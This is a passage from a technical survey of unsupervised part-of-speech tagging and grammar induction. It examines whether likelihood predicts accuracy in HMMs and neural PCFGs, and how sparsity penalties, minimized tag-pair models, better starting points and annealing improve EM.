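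Over 100 runs, average 1-to-1 accuracy stayed at 0.478 and many-to-1 accuracy fell from 0.516 to 0.512. But the constraint made perplexity a better guide to which runs were more accurate, raising its rank correlation with many-to-1 accuracy from 0.48 to 0.66. The experiment does not directly test Johnson's diagnosis, because it controlled the number of different words in a class, not the number of tokens, and Clark's tagger already favors unequal classes. Still, it illustrates that a tagger can have classes of realistic sizes and put the wrong words in them.

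A tagger can still score well when it spreads words too evenly. Blunsom and Cohn (2011), in *A Hierarchical Pitman-Yor Process HMM for Unsupervised Part of Speech Induction*, reached 77.5% many-to-1 accuracy with 45 states, yet their best taggers distributed words more evenly than the treebank. They doubted that a tagger should imitate the treebank in this, since the treebank has separate tags for very rare phenomena but puts a wide range of nouns under one tag. Many-to-1 accuracy does not penalize splitting those nouns, so their result does not contradict Johnson's explanation of the low 1-to-1 scores.

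We also can't tell from the sizes of the states whether the search or the objective caused the even spread. Johnson started EM with small random differences between states, so they probably began at similar sizes. If the search got stuck near its starting point, the states would stay similar in size even if less equal states had a higher likelihood. Ruling this out would require comparing the likelihoods of even and uneven solutions, which Johnson does not report.

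Liang and Klein's experiment provides a little of the missing evidence. Their HMM started with the treebank's unequal tag frequencies, so a random start with equal-sized tags cannot explain why EM filled the state for "#" with proper nouns.

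## Whether likelihood predicts accuracy across many trained parsers

Running EM from many starting points and keeping the run with the highest likelihood can help when the search stops at a poor local maximum, but it improves parsing only if the more likely runs also parse more accurately. Smith (2006) tested whether they do for the DMV in *Novel Estimation Methods for Unsupervised Discovery of Latent Structure in Natural Language*.

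### A hundred runs of the DMV

Smith drew 100 sets of parameters at random, ran EM from each on the tags of 5,301 short newspaper sentences, and scored the resulting models on 530 others. The correlation between a model's log-likelihood and its directed accuracy was 0.12 before EM and 0.40 after, so likelihood accounted for only 16% of the variance in accuracy among the trained models. Their accuracies varied widely even though their likelihoods were similar.

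Smith then used 531 further sentences to compare two ways of choosing among the trained models. The model that was most accurate on these sentences' annotated trees scored 63.4% on the test sentences. Choosing by the likelihood of the same sentences without annotation gave much worse results, which did not steadily improve as more runs became available.

A smaller comparison would have hidden the problem. Smith also tried three starting points designed by hand:

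| Starting point | Cross-entropy, bits per sentence | Directed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All trees equally probable | 30.60 → 26.07 | 31.0% → 22.7% |
| Strong preference for short links | 30.95 → 25.15 | 32.2% → 41.6% |
| Weak preference for short links | 30.64 → 26.07 | 27.4% → 22.7% |

EM lowers the cross-entropy by more than four bits in every row, but accuracy rises in only one and falls in the other two. Among the three trained models, however, the one with the highest likelihood is also the most accurate. When Smith also varied the amount of smoothing, choosing a model by likelihood gave the same result as choosing it with annotated trees. Someone who saw only these runs could have concluded that likelihood predicts accuracy well.

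A few annotated sentences are enough to choose a better model than the training objective does. Among models trained with another objective, contrastive estimation, the one chosen using five annotated sentences had 57.6% accuracy, as good as the one chosen using 500. The one chosen using the objective itself had 47.3%. But a DMV with parameters counted directly from five annotated sentences reaches 56%, and one counted from 531 reaches 81.1%, so annotation is usually more useful as training data. Smith concedes this but argues that researchers had long been using annotated trees to choose models without saying so, because they knew from earlier papers what had scored well.

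Klein and Manning's constituent-context model of 2002 learned good trees through EM training. This shows that raising a likelihood can lead to good trees, but not that the more likely of two trained models has the better ones. The model gives every stretch of tags in a sentence one probability as a phrase and another as a non-phrase. Because the stretches overlap, the model generates each word many times, and the quantity it maximizes is not the ordinary probability of the sentence. Smith says that the model works very well for unlabelled trees but has too many parameters to extend well to long sentences.

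### Neural PCFGs

Better search can still help a great deal. In *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019) trained a PCFG on the words of the *Wall Street Journal*, without tags and including long sentences. It had 30 phrase symbols and 60 word classes, which allows 30 × 90 × 90 = 243,000 rules that split a phrase in two.

A plain PCFG stores a separate probability for each rule. A neural PCFG computes the probabilities from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that training adjusts. Each phrase symbol A has an embedding w_A, and each possible pair of children has an embedding u_BC and a single number b_BC:

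q(A → B C) = exp(u_BC · w_A + b_BC) / Σ over B′, C′ of exp(u_B′C′ · w_A + b_B′C′)

A small neural network does the same for the rules that produce words. Training still maximizes the likelihood, which the inside algorithm computes by summing over all trees, but it uses gradient ascent instead of re-estimating each rule's probability from its expected count.

The rules now share parameters. To make A → B C more probable, training moves w_A towards u_BC, which also favors other pairs whose embeddings point in a similar direction. In a plain PCFG, EM estimates a separate probability for each pair.

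The neural PCFG reached an average F1 of 50.8, against 39.5 for right-branching trees. The plain PCFG stayed below 35, even though Kim and colleagues searched thoroughly for good training settings. The right-branching score is lower than the 60% Klein and Manning reported because they used sentences of at most ten words.

The plain and neural PCFGs make the same assumptions about sentences. With 256 numbers per embedding and only 30 phrase symbols, the neural PCFG can also reproduce any plain PCFG of this size in which every rule has a nonzero probability. The best attainable likelihood is therefore the same for both, but the plain PCFG had much higher perplexity on the training text. Its training ended at a poor solution, so at least part of its failure was optimization error.

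The embeddings may also influence which of several solutions with equal likelihood training finds, and the effect of this bias is hard to separate from that of better search. Solutions varied between runs of the neural PCFG. When Kim and colleagues compared the trees from four runs with each other, the average F1 was only 65.2. They also used annotated trees to choose settings such as the number of symbols, so the result depended partly on human guidance.

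Likelihood predicts accuracy even less well across different kinds of models. Kim and colleagues' best parser was a compound PCFG, which lets rule probabilities vary from sentence to sentence. Its best run had an F1 of 60.1 and a perplexity of 196.3. Two neural language models that build trees internally, PRPN and ON, predicted words far better, with perplexities of about 87, but their best F1 scores were 47.9 and 50.0.

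In one variant, Kim and colleagues let the compound PCFG use all the preceding words to predict the next one. Its perplexity came close to that of an ordinary neural language model, but its F1 fell to about 25, probably because useful trees add little to the likelihood once the model can predict well from the preceding words.

### Likelihood and F1 in eight runs of five models

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*, made the comparison within each type of neural PCFG. They took five variants and trained each one eight times by likelihood, changing only the random start. For every sentence in a validation set, they ranked the eight models by the probability they gave the sentence and by the F1 of the tree they produced. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they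 are unrelated. Averaged over sentences, it came to:

| Model | Likelihood and F1 | SemInfo and F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural PCFG | −0.01 | 0.63 |
| Compound PCFG | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| TN-PCFG | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| SN-PCFG | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| SC-PCFG | −0.00 | 0.64 |

The last three models simplify the rule probabilities so that the grammar can have many more symbols. Chen and colleagues propose SemInfo as an alternative measure.

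The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on much besides the sentence's tree. For example, one run may predict a rare word better than another run does. Chen and colleagues therefore also averaged likelihood and F1 over the whole validation set, and compared models saved at different stages of training. For the neural PCFG, the correlation between the two averages was strong early in training but fell below 0.4 late in training.

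The strong early correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because each stage covers thousands of training steps, and at first both likelihood and F1 improve with time. Later copies will then tend to score higher on both, even if likelihood doesn't predict which run will end up best. Pooling the models from before and after EM in Smith's experiment would probably show the same pattern, because EM usually improved the random models.

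By the end of training, the runs have almost the same likelihood, so there is little variation in likelihood for F1 to correlate with. Eight runs are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If likelihood and accuracy were unrelated, the rank correlation across eight independent runs would still have a standard deviation of about 0.38, so a value just below 0.4 is compatible with either no relation or a moderate one.

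A correlation near zero suggests that good and bad trees have nearly the same likelihood. If the worse trees among these runs had higher likelihood, the correlation would be negative. Liang and Klein's runs that started from the treebank's parameters are better evidence that worse trees can have higher likelihood. The correlation also provides no information about any far more likely grammar that none of the runs found.

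### Using paraphrases to find phrases

SemInfo, short for semantic information, is based on the idea that a phrase tends to stay together when someone rewords the sentence. De Marcken used the same idea when he pointed out that "on ice" can move as a unit. Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o mini reword each sentence, for example by making it passive, turning it into a question or moving a phrase to the front.

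"Factory payrolls fell in September" can be paraphrased as "What fell in September was factory payrolls". The two sentences share the strings "fell in September" and "factory payrolls", both of which are phrases in the treebank's tree. Another paraphrase, "In September, factory payrolls fell", shares the phrase "in September" with the original, but also "factory payrolls fell", which is not a phrase. The method counts only the longest shared strings, so it does not count "fell in" when it occurs inside "fell in September".

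The score of a tree adds up the scores of its phrases s:

SemInfo(tree) = Σ over s of F(s) × log(N / N_s)

F(s) measures how often the paraphrases preserve s as one of these longest strings. N is the number of sentences in the corpus, and N_s is the number of sentences for which s is such a string. The logarithm gives less weight to strings that many sentences share.

During training, the program samples trees from the parser and makes those with above-average SemInfo more probable. Chen and colleagues kept the likelihood in the objective because it made training much more stable. Across the five models and four languages, F1 rose by an average of 7.85 points compared with likelihood alone:

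- English: 13.1 points
- French: 7.3 points
- Chinese: 6.0 points
- German: 4.9 points

The improvement was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 combinations, though the compound PCFG got about one point worse on Chinese. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in the table, which came from models trained by likelihood. A measure that correlates with accuracy among such models might stop doing so once models are trained to maximize it.

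The trained grammar contributes to the result. Choosing the tree with the highest SemInfo, without a trained grammar, gave an F1 of 58.3 on English, while the five trained models scored between 64.5 and 67.3. Asking GPT-4o mini for the tree directly gave only 36.2. However, the paraphrases draw on the language model's knowledge of English, and the paraphrasing instructions resemble the tests linguists use to identify phrases. The learner therefore has evidence it could not get from the original sentences alone.

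### Scores in 2026

*Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) compares English results from both objectives. Hol-PCFG is the paper's own model. On this test set, right-branching trees score 39.5, and binary trees can score at most 84.3.

| Model | F1, trained by likelihood | F1, trained with SemInfo |
|---|---|---|
| Neural PCFG | 50.8 | 63.6 |
| SC-PCFG | 60.6 | 66.9 |
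| SN-PCFG | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| Hol-PCFG | 64.6 | 68.1 |

SemInfo's advantage over likelihood is 1.7 points for SN-PCFG and 3.5 for Hol-PCFG, much less than the average of 13.1 that Chen and colleagues found on English. They compared models with the same number of symbols, but in this table the likelihood scores for these two parsers come from grammars with 4,096 phrase symbols and the SemInfo scores from grammars with 1,024. A larger grammar trained by likelihood can apparently make up much of the difference on English.

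The form of the rule probabilities also matters a great deal. Hol-PCFG replaces the neural networks that score rules with a fixed formula, called circular correlation, for combining the embeddings of a parent a and a child b:

(a ⋆ b)_k = Σ over i of a_i × b_(k+i), with positions wrapping around at the end

Swapping a and b changes the result, so the formula distinguishes a parent from its child. When Yamaki and colleagues used two formulas that ignore the order, F1 under likelihood training fell from 64.6 to 50.9 and 52.3, with the same number of parameters. When they let the embeddings grow without limit, three of five runs scored below 24. With SemInfo, the same three changes lowered F1 by only five to seven points on average.

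All the likelihood-trained versions had the same objective, so the objective alone cannot explain why one scores 64.6 F1 and another 50.9. But we can't tell from F1 scores whether the weaker versions failed to reach a high likelihood or reached it with worse trees.

### Symbols that collapse into one another

The shared embeddings that help a neural PCFG can also make its symbols too similar. *Probability Distribution Collapse* (Park and Kim, 2025) found that many pairs of phrase symbols had nearly the same rule probabilities. On a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to about 0.7 (no overlap), two symbols that differed by 0.2 shared 71% of the rules that made up most of their probability. Lari and Young's palindrome grammars wasted symbols in a similar way.

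One cause is the formula for the rule probabilities. The score u_BC · w_A depends on the length of u_BC, and every parent symbol uses the same u_BC. If training lengthens u_BC to suit one parent, the scores for the other parents change too. Park and Kim fixed the length of these embeddings and changed the network so that training would not push its values to extremes.

On its own, the new design lowered F1 from 52.3 to 46.2, although its scores varied widely between runs. It helped only when combined with parse-focusing, which guides training with trees from other unsupervised parsers. With parse-focusing and 30 phrase symbols, the ordinary neural PCFG reached an F1 of 68.3 and the new design reached 69.4, or 70.2 with 90 symbols. Making the symbols more distinct lets a small grammar express more, but likelihood training produced better trees with it only when guided by other parsers' trees.

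## Repairs that favour few tags per word and small grammars

In annotated text, most words take only one or two tags, and many pairs of tags never occur next to each other. Maximum likelihood does not favour this sparsity, and EM's output is much less sparse than the annotation. Several researchers kept the same HMM or DMV but added a preference for sparsity to see whether accuracy would improve. Some added it through a prior on the model's probabilities, some by limiting the tag pairs the model could use, and some by adjusting EM's estimates of each word's tag or each dependency link.

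### A prior on the probabilities

A Dirichlet prior gives a density to every set of probabilities θ₁, …, θ_K that add up to one:

p(θ₁, …, θ_K) ∝ θ₁^(β − 1) × … × θ_K^(β − 1)

β is the concentration of the prior, which is flat at β = 1. With two options and β = 0.1, a split of 99% to 1% has 18 times the density of an even split. With β = 2, the even split has 25 times the density of the 99% to 1% split.

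A low concentration β in the prior also makes the model reuse the tag sequences it already has. If a context has occurred n times and tag k followed it n_k times, the probability that k follows it next time is (n_k + β) / (n + Kβ), where K is the number of tags. Suppose there are 45 tags and a noun has followed a certain context all ten times. The probability of another noun is 11/55, or 20%, with β = 1 and rises to 98.7% with β = 0.003.

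Goldwater and Griffiths (2007), in *A Fully Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging*, used such priors in an HMM that conditions each tag on the previous two. They averaged over all parameter values and looked for tags that are probable across the whole range. They could not look for the most probable parameters, because with β below 1 the density becomes infinite wherever a probability is zero.

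They illustrate the difference with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have some unknown bias. After six heads in ten flips, the best-fitting bias is 0.6, and a coin with that bias fits the flips better than a fair one. But when all possible biases are averaged over, the probability that the coin is biased is only 31%. That probability would exceed one half only with at least eight heads or at most two.

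For tagging, Goldwater and Griffiths used Gibbs sampling. The program starts with random tags and makes 20,000 passes, redrawing each tag given all the others and gradually reducing the randomness so that the tags settle into a probable arrangement. On 24,000 words of the *Wall Street Journal*, with a full dictionary, accuracy was 74.5% for EM, 83.9% for the sampler with flat priors and 86.8% with the best sparse prior.

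Sparsity therefore accounts for only 2.9 of the 12.3 points gained. The other 9.4 came from averaging over parameters, or from using a sampler that searches differently from EM. The best setting had a sparse prior only on the tag sequences (concentration 0.003) and a flat prior on the words each tag produces. Goldwater and Griffiths found this setting by checking results against the correct tags. When the program inferred the concentrations from the text instead, accuracy was about 85%.

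They then reduced the dictionary, using a coarser set of 17 tags. A word that occurred less often than the cutoff could take any tag.

| Dictionary covers words occurring at least | Possible tags per word of text | EM | One word prior for all tags | A separate word prior for each tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once | 1.9 | 83.2% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| 2 times | 4.4 | 70.6% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| 3 times | 5.5 | 65.5% | 71.0% | 65.0% |
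| 5 times | 6.8 | 59.0% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 50.9% | 58.0% | 49.7% |

With a single word prior, the model keeps its advantage over EM as the dictionary shrinks, but its accuracy still falls by 28 points. The more flexible version loses its advantage at a cutoff of three. It creates one or two classes of only rare words and spreads probability evenly over them, which lets all the other classes be very sparse.

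### Longer texts and more states

In these experiments, EM's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 78.3% as the text grew from 12,000 to 96,000 words, while the Bayesian versions stayed near 85%. A prior has less influence on a longer text because its contribution stays the same while the counts grow.

Johnson had found that the same kind of Gibbs sampler did worse than EM on the whole treebank without a dictionary. To resolve the contradiction, Gao and Johnson compared EM with variational Bayes and four Gibbs samplers on texts of three sizes, again without a dictionary. The table gives 1-to-1 accuracy followed by many-to-1 accuracy. Of the samplers, it includes only the type that the earlier papers used.

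| Words of text | States | EM | Variational Bayes | Gibbs sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 17 | 0.28 / 0.47 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.39 / 0.62 |
| 24,000 | 50 | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.58 |
| 120,000 | 17 | 0.35 / 0.56 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.65 |
| 120,000 | 50 | 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.65 |
| 1,170,000 | 17 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| 1,170,000 | 50 | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.61 |

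With 24,000 words and 50 states, the sampler scores far higher than EM on both 1-to-1 and many-to-1 accuracy. On the full treebank with 50 states, it still scores higher on 1-to-1 but slightly lower on many-to-1, although it had not converged after weeks of running. Variational Bayes has the best 1-to-1 score in the table, yet with 120,000 words and 17 states its many-to-1 score is 20 points below EM's.

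Gao and Johnson also gave the Bayesian methods an advantage by reporting the best of eight prior settings for each, since EM has no such settings. So a sparse prior clearly helps when text is scarce, but its benefit on a large text depends on the measure.

### The fewest tag pairs

In *Minimized Models for Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging*, Ravi and Knight (2009) tried to find the smallest grammar that can explain a text, measuring size by the number of different pairs of adjacent tags. Their text had 24,115 words, and a full dictionary left about 10⁶⁴²⁵ ways to tag it.

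Plain EM was 81.7% accurate in an HMM that conditions each tag on one previous tag. That is seven points better than EM with two previous tags, so simplifying the model gives more than half the gain that Goldwater and Griffiths got from their Bayesian method. But EM still misused rare tags, as Wang and Schuurmans had found. It tagged all 517 occurrences of "a" as a symbol and most occurrences of "in" as a foreign word. Its output contained 915 different tag pairs, compared with 760 in the annotation.

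Ravi and Knight use "they can fish . I fish" to illustrate the search for a smaller set. The dictionary allows "can" to be an auxiliary (AUX) or a main verb (V), and "fish" to be a noun or a verb. Of the eight possible taggings, these three matter most:

| Tagging | Different tag pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| PRO AUX V . PRO V (intended) | PRO–AUX, AUX–V, V–., .–PRO, PRO–V | 5 |
| PRO V N . PRO V | PRO–V, V–N, N–., .–PRO | 4 |
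| PRO V V . PRO V | PRO–V, V–V, V–., .–PRO | 4 |

Even on six tokens, the new criterion ranks the intended tagging below two wrong ones, because treating "can" as an auxiliary requires an extra pair. The two wrong taggings tie for the smallest set, so the criterion gives no way to choose between them. One means that they put fish into cans, and the other makes no sense.

For the full text, Ravi and Knight used integer programming, a method for finding the best solution when every variable is a whole number. One set of variables records which tag follows which at each position, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Another records which tag pairs the grammar contains. The constraints require a single path of tags through the text and allow one tag to follow another only if the grammar contains that pair. The program then minimizes the number of pairs in the grammar.

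The smallest set of tag pairs that can explain the text has 459 pairs, far fewer than the 760 in the annotation. The program found one such set, but others of the same size also exist. The set it found allows about 10⁴³⁷⁸ taggings of the text, with accuracies from 50.8% to 90.3%. Ravi and Knight therefore ran EM with only the pairs in that set allowed, which raised accuracy to 84.5%. Of the tag pairs in EM's output, 94% also occur in the annotation, but the output includes only 57% of the annotation's pairs.

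A larger improvement came when they alternated between restricting the pairs and restricting the dictionary:

| Run of EM | Accuracy | Tag pairs in the output |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, full dictionary | 81.7% | 915 |
| Smallest set of pairs, full dictionary | 84.5% | 459 |
| All pairs, only the dictionary entries kept by the previous run | 91.3% | 606 |
| Only the pairs kept by the previous run, full dictionary | 91.5% | 593 |
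| All pairs, only the dictionary entries kept by the previous run | 91.6% | 603 |

Most of the gain came at the third row, where the program had eliminated bad dictionary entries, such as the one listing "a" as a symbol. Banko and Moore had also seen a large improvement from removing such entries, but they used annotated text to do it. Ravi and Knight removed them automatically, although the dictionary itself still came from the treebank.

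Better search explains little of the improvement. When Ravi and Knight ran plain EM from 100 random starts and kept the run with the highest likelihood, accuracy rose only to 83.8%. Forbidding tag pairs cannot raise the highest attainable likelihood, since the unrestricted model can give those pairs zero probability. But Ravi and Knight do not report likelihoods for the restricted runs, so the restrictions may also have helped EM avoid some poor local optima.

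Integer programming is too slow for the whole treebank. Ravi, Vaswani and colleagues (2010), in *Fast, Greedy Model Minimization for Unsupervised Tagging*, replaced it with an approximation that repeatedly adds the tag pair covering the most words not yet covered, then fills any gaps in the path. On the small text, the approximation used 478 pairs instead of 459 but was just as accurate (91.6%), so finding the exact minimum is evidently not essential. On an Italian text, accuracy rose from 83.4% with EM to 88.0%.

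On the whole treebank of 973,000 words, the approximation scored 87.1% and EM 82.3%, which halves the advantage. A likely reason is that the method counts a pair that occurs once the same as one that occurs thousands of times. A longer text contains more unusual sentences, and the grammar needs enough pairs to cover all of them.

### Few tags per word in the guesses

A prior on an HMM's word probabilities can make each tag produce few different words, but researchers want each word to take few tags. In *Posterior vs. Parameter Sparsity in Latent Variable Models*, Graça, Ganchev and colleagues point out that the two preferences conflict for nouns and verbs, which have to cover thousands of words. Their English corpus has 23,768 different words and 17 tags, so even if every word had exactly one tag, the average tag would cover about 1,400 words.

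They therefore placed the preference on the model's guesses about the text. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, describe the general method. Instead of using p(y | x; θ) itself as the guesses q(y), the constrained E-step chooses the closest distribution to it that respects given limits b on the average values of some features f:

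minimize KL(q ‖ p) = Σ over y of q(y) log [ q(y) / p(y | x; θ) ], subject to E_q[f(x, y)] ≤ b

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The solution has a simple form:

q(y) ∝ p(y | x; θ) × exp(−λ · f(x, y))

Each λ is just large enough to enforce its limit, and the M-step is unchanged. F(q, θ) equals the log-likelihood minus the KL divergence, so this fits the earlier proof that EM never lowers the likelihood. Constrained EM never lowers the log-likelihood minus the smallest divergence from a permitted q, but it may lower the likelihood itself.

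The method can express preferences that an HMM cannot represent directly. For example, to require at least one verb in each sentence, an HMM's states would have to record whether a verb has already occurred. Imposing the requirement as a constraint on q adds only one number, λ, per sentence, but the requirement then holds only on average over the possible taggings.

To limit the tags per word, Graça and colleagues use a penalty in place of a fixed limit:

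minimize KL(q ‖ p) + σ × Σ over words w and tags t of (the highest probability that q gives t at any occurrence of w)

Confidently assigning a tag to one occurrence of a word adds a lot to the sum, but assigning the same tag to other occurrences of that word adds nothing more. If each word has a single tag, assigned with certainty every time, the sum equals the number of different words.

Suppose "fish" occurs four times and can be a noun or a verb. The model gives "noun" a probability of 0.90 at the first three occurrences and 0.20 at the fourth. The highest probabilities are 0.90 for "noun" and 0.80 for "verb", which add up to 1.70. With σ = 2, and treating the occurrences as independent, the best q is:

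| Occurrence | Noun, before | Noun, after |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The sum is now 0.82 + 0.35 = 1.17. The penalty on "verb" falls entirely on the fourth occurrence and multiplies its weight by e⁻². The penalty on "noun" is spread over three occurrences, so it multiplies each weight by only e^(−2/3). The fourth "fish" therefore becomes a noun. This corrects a mistake if the word was a noun, but introduces one if the sentence was "I fish".

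Graça and colleagues trained HMMs without a dictionary, using as many states as the treebank had tags. The table gives many-to-1 accuracy, then 1-to-1 accuracy. Each method's results come from the same setting in all three languages.

| Training | English | Portuguese | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 67.5 / 46.4 | 64.0 / 40.4 | 59.4 / 42.0 |
| Sparse prior on word probabilities | 68.2 / 52.8 | 60.4 / 51.1 | 54.9 / 46.4 |
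| Penalty on tags per word | 70.2 / 49.5 | 69.2 / 43.2 | 66.0 / 48.7 |

The penalty improves on EM in every column. It does better than the prior on many-to-1 accuracy in all three languages, but worse on 1-to-1 accuracy in two. On Portuguese, the prior's states were closer in size to the real tags, as in Johnson's runs, but they carried less information about the tags than even EM's states did, while the penalty's carried the most. The prior and the penalty gave each word about the same number of tags by this measure, so the difference in accuracy depends on which tags they removed.

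### Few kinds of dependency

*Sparsity in Dependency Grammar Induction* (Gillenwater, Ganchev and colleagues, 2010) applied the penalty to the DMV, where it limits the number of different head-dependent tag pairs. A Dirichlet prior instead makes each head tag take few kinds of dependents. That suits determiners, which have hardly any, but not verbs, which have many.

The penalty also helps decide which of two words is the head. If the noun depends on the determiner in "the house fell", the trees for that sentence and "houses fell" need three kinds of link: determiner under verb, noun under determiner and noun under verb. If the determiner depends on the noun, they need only noun under verb and determiner under noun. Nouns can occur without determiners but determiners rarely occur without nouns, so the penalty favours the linguists' analysis, in which the noun is the head.

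A longer paper, *Posterior Sparsity in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (2011), reports that this correction occurred in many languages. On English sentences of up to ten words, the DMV's directed accuracy was 45.8% with EM, 46.4% with the best sparse prior and between 60.5% and 62.0% with the penalty, depending on its strength. A version of the penalty that counts links slightly differently reached at most 55.3% on English, but its average gain over EM across twelve languages was slightly larger, at 6.5 points against 6.1.

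In most of the twelve languages, the penalty produced fewer kinds of dependency than the treebank annotation has, so these gains do not come from matching the treebank's sparsity. Ravi and Knight's smallest set likewise had fewer tag pairs than the annotation. The correct analysis is sparser than EM's but not the sparsest available, so a learner also needs a limit on how sparse its analysis becomes.

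Gillenwater and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the strength from unlabelled text. The value of the training objective on held-out sentences did not indicate the best strength. They also tried measuring how varied the contexts of each phrase are, but correct trees scored better than EM's in only about half the languages. They therefore chose the strength using English trees and applied it to the other eleven languages. On English, small changes in strength could abruptly change the accuracy for whole categories of words, and they describe the problem as still "very underspecified".

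The English annotation makes a modal verb such as "will" the head of the main verb, but the penalized model often did the reverse, an error that is not among EM's fifteen most common. The penalty probably caused this error in the same way that it corrected the determiners. Verbs often occur without modals, while modals rarely occur without verbs, so making the verb the head requires one fewer kind of link. Gillenwater and colleagues consider the English convention fairly arbitrary, and some of their other treebanks use the opposite one.

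## Repairs by starting point, annealing and order of examples

A sparsity penalty changes the training objective. Other repairs mostly keep likelihood as the objective and change how EM searches: where it starts, how quickly it settles on an analysis, or which sentences it uses first. These changes can help even if the parameters with the highest likelihood give the wrong trees. EM climbs from its starting point to a local optimum, often a nearby one, and an optimum with a slightly lower likelihood may have much better trees.

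### Similar likelihood, different tags

In *Observational Initialization of Type-Supervised Taggers*, Zhang and DeNero (2014) measured how much the starting point matters for an HMM tagger. Their dictionary listed every tag each word has in the treebank. They either estimated the starting probabilities from counts in annotated text or made them uniform. The table gives the percentage of words tagged correctly before EM and after thirty iterations.

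| Starting word probabilities | Starting transition probabilities | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 72.0 → 82.1 | 77.2 → 88.8 |
| From annotation | Uniform | 92.8 → 91.0 | 90.7 → 89.0 |
| Uniform | From annotation | 93.5 → 93.7 | 94.8 → 92.0 |
| From annotation | From annotation | 96.7 → 94.1 | 97.0 → 92.9 |
| Uniform | From unambiguous word pairs | 89.2 → 92.1 | 92.7 → 92.1 |

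In English, the first four starts lead to nearly the same likelihood, but their accuracies differ by up to twelve points. In Liang and Klein's terms, the uniform start's low accuracy therefore looks more like a tie between good and bad taggers than an optimization error (a failure to raise the likelihood). The tie may not be exact, however. Zhang and DeNero plot the log-likelihood in millions, so a difference of 10,000 would hardly be visible, although it would make the text e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as probable.

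Accurate transition probabilities helped more than accurate word probabilities, even though the English model has only 1,858 transition probabilities and 57,390 word probabilities. Word probabilities had mattered slightly more in Elworthy's runs, but he reported the best of thirty iterations, so his results would not show any later decline.

The starting point in the last row needs no annotation beyond the dictionary. If "they" can only be a pronoun and "went" only a past-tense verb, every "they went" in the raw text is an unambiguous example of a verb following a pronoun. Zhang and DeNero counted such pairs, which make up 28% of all adjacent word pairs in the English text, and used the counts to set the starting transition probabilities. This removed 56% of the errors that remained with a uniform start.

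Zhang and DeNero found this somewhat surprising, because EM also counts these pairs when it starts from uniform probabilities. A likely explanation is that EM initially spreads the other 72% of pairs over many combinations of tags, and these poor guesses outweigh the examples whose tags are certain. They leave open whether the method works as well with a dictionary that does not come from a treebank.

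### Estimating each word's tags from similar words

Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad (2008), in *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)*, had a more practical reason for improving the starting point. They wanted to build a Hebrew tagger, and they had a good dictionary and plenty of raw text but hardly any annotated text.

One of Goldberg and colleagues' methods uses related word forms. The Hebrew word ילד can mean "boy" or "gave birth". The program estimates how often it is a noun from less ambiguous forms, by comparing the frequencies of nouns such as "boys" and "the boys" with those of verbs such as "she gave birth" and "they gave birth". For English, which has fewer inflections, they used suffixes.

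Their other method uses neighboring words. It estimates how probable each tag is in a context by averaging over the words that occur there, then re-estimates each word's tags by averaging over its contexts:

p(t | c) ∝ Σ over words w of p(t | w) × p(w | c)

p(t | w) ∝ Σ over contexts c of p(t | c) × p(c | w), for the tags t that the dictionary allows

For example, if most words between "the" and "of" are nouns, an ambiguous word that often occurs there becomes more likely to be a noun. The program repeats the two steps several times before EM begins. The table gives accuracy after EM.

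| Starting word probabilities | Hebrew, about 3,560 tags | English, 17 tags | English, 46 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 85.5% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| From word forms | 87.7% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| From neighboring words | 85.3% | 92.9% | 91.2% |
| From both | 88.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% |

Word forms were more useful in Hebrew, while neighboring words were more useful in English. A good starting point mattered more when the English dictionary was small. When the dictionary included only words that occur at least three times in the test text, the combined starting point raised accuracy on the 17 tags from 79.6% to 86.4%.

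Adding linguistic knowledge to the starting point can also do harm. Goldberg and colleagues wrote four rules for Hebrew, including one that a verb cannot precede the preposition "of", and gave the forbidden tag sequences zero probability. EM cannot raise a probability from zero, and about 5% of the sentences broke the rules. Adding the rules to the best starting point lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.1%. Using 10,000 annotated words to set the initial transition probabilities instead raised it to 89.4%.

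Part of the high English accuracy comes from the dictionary. The treebank's annotators had given "the" six tags, five of them by mistake, so Goldberg and colleagues corrected the entries for the twenty most frequent words. This may help explain why their HMM reached 88.3% on the full tagset from a uniform start, compared with 82.1% for Zhang and DeNero's, although the two HMMs also differ.

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that learning a tagger is mainly a search problem. They show that some starting points lead to better taggers, but they do not report likelihoods, so it is unclear whether the better taggers also have higher likelihood. Zhang and DeNero's results suggest that a search guided only by likelihood would do little to favor them.

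### Deterministic annealing

Another approach is to make the result depend less on the start. Smith and Eisner, in *Annealing Techniques for Unsupervised Statistical Language Learning*, tried deterministic annealing, which delays EM's commitment to particular analyses. It changes the E-step to

q(y) ∝ p(x, y; θ)^β

where β begins near 0 and gradually rises to 1. In the toy corpus, the starting parameters gave the two taggings of "fish swim" 80% and 20%. With β = 0.1, the E-step would use 53% and 47%, and with β = 0.5 it would use 67% and 33%. At β = 1, the method is ordinary EM.

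The corresponding objective is

F(q, θ, β) = (1/β) × H(q) + Σ over y of q(y) log p(x, y; θ)

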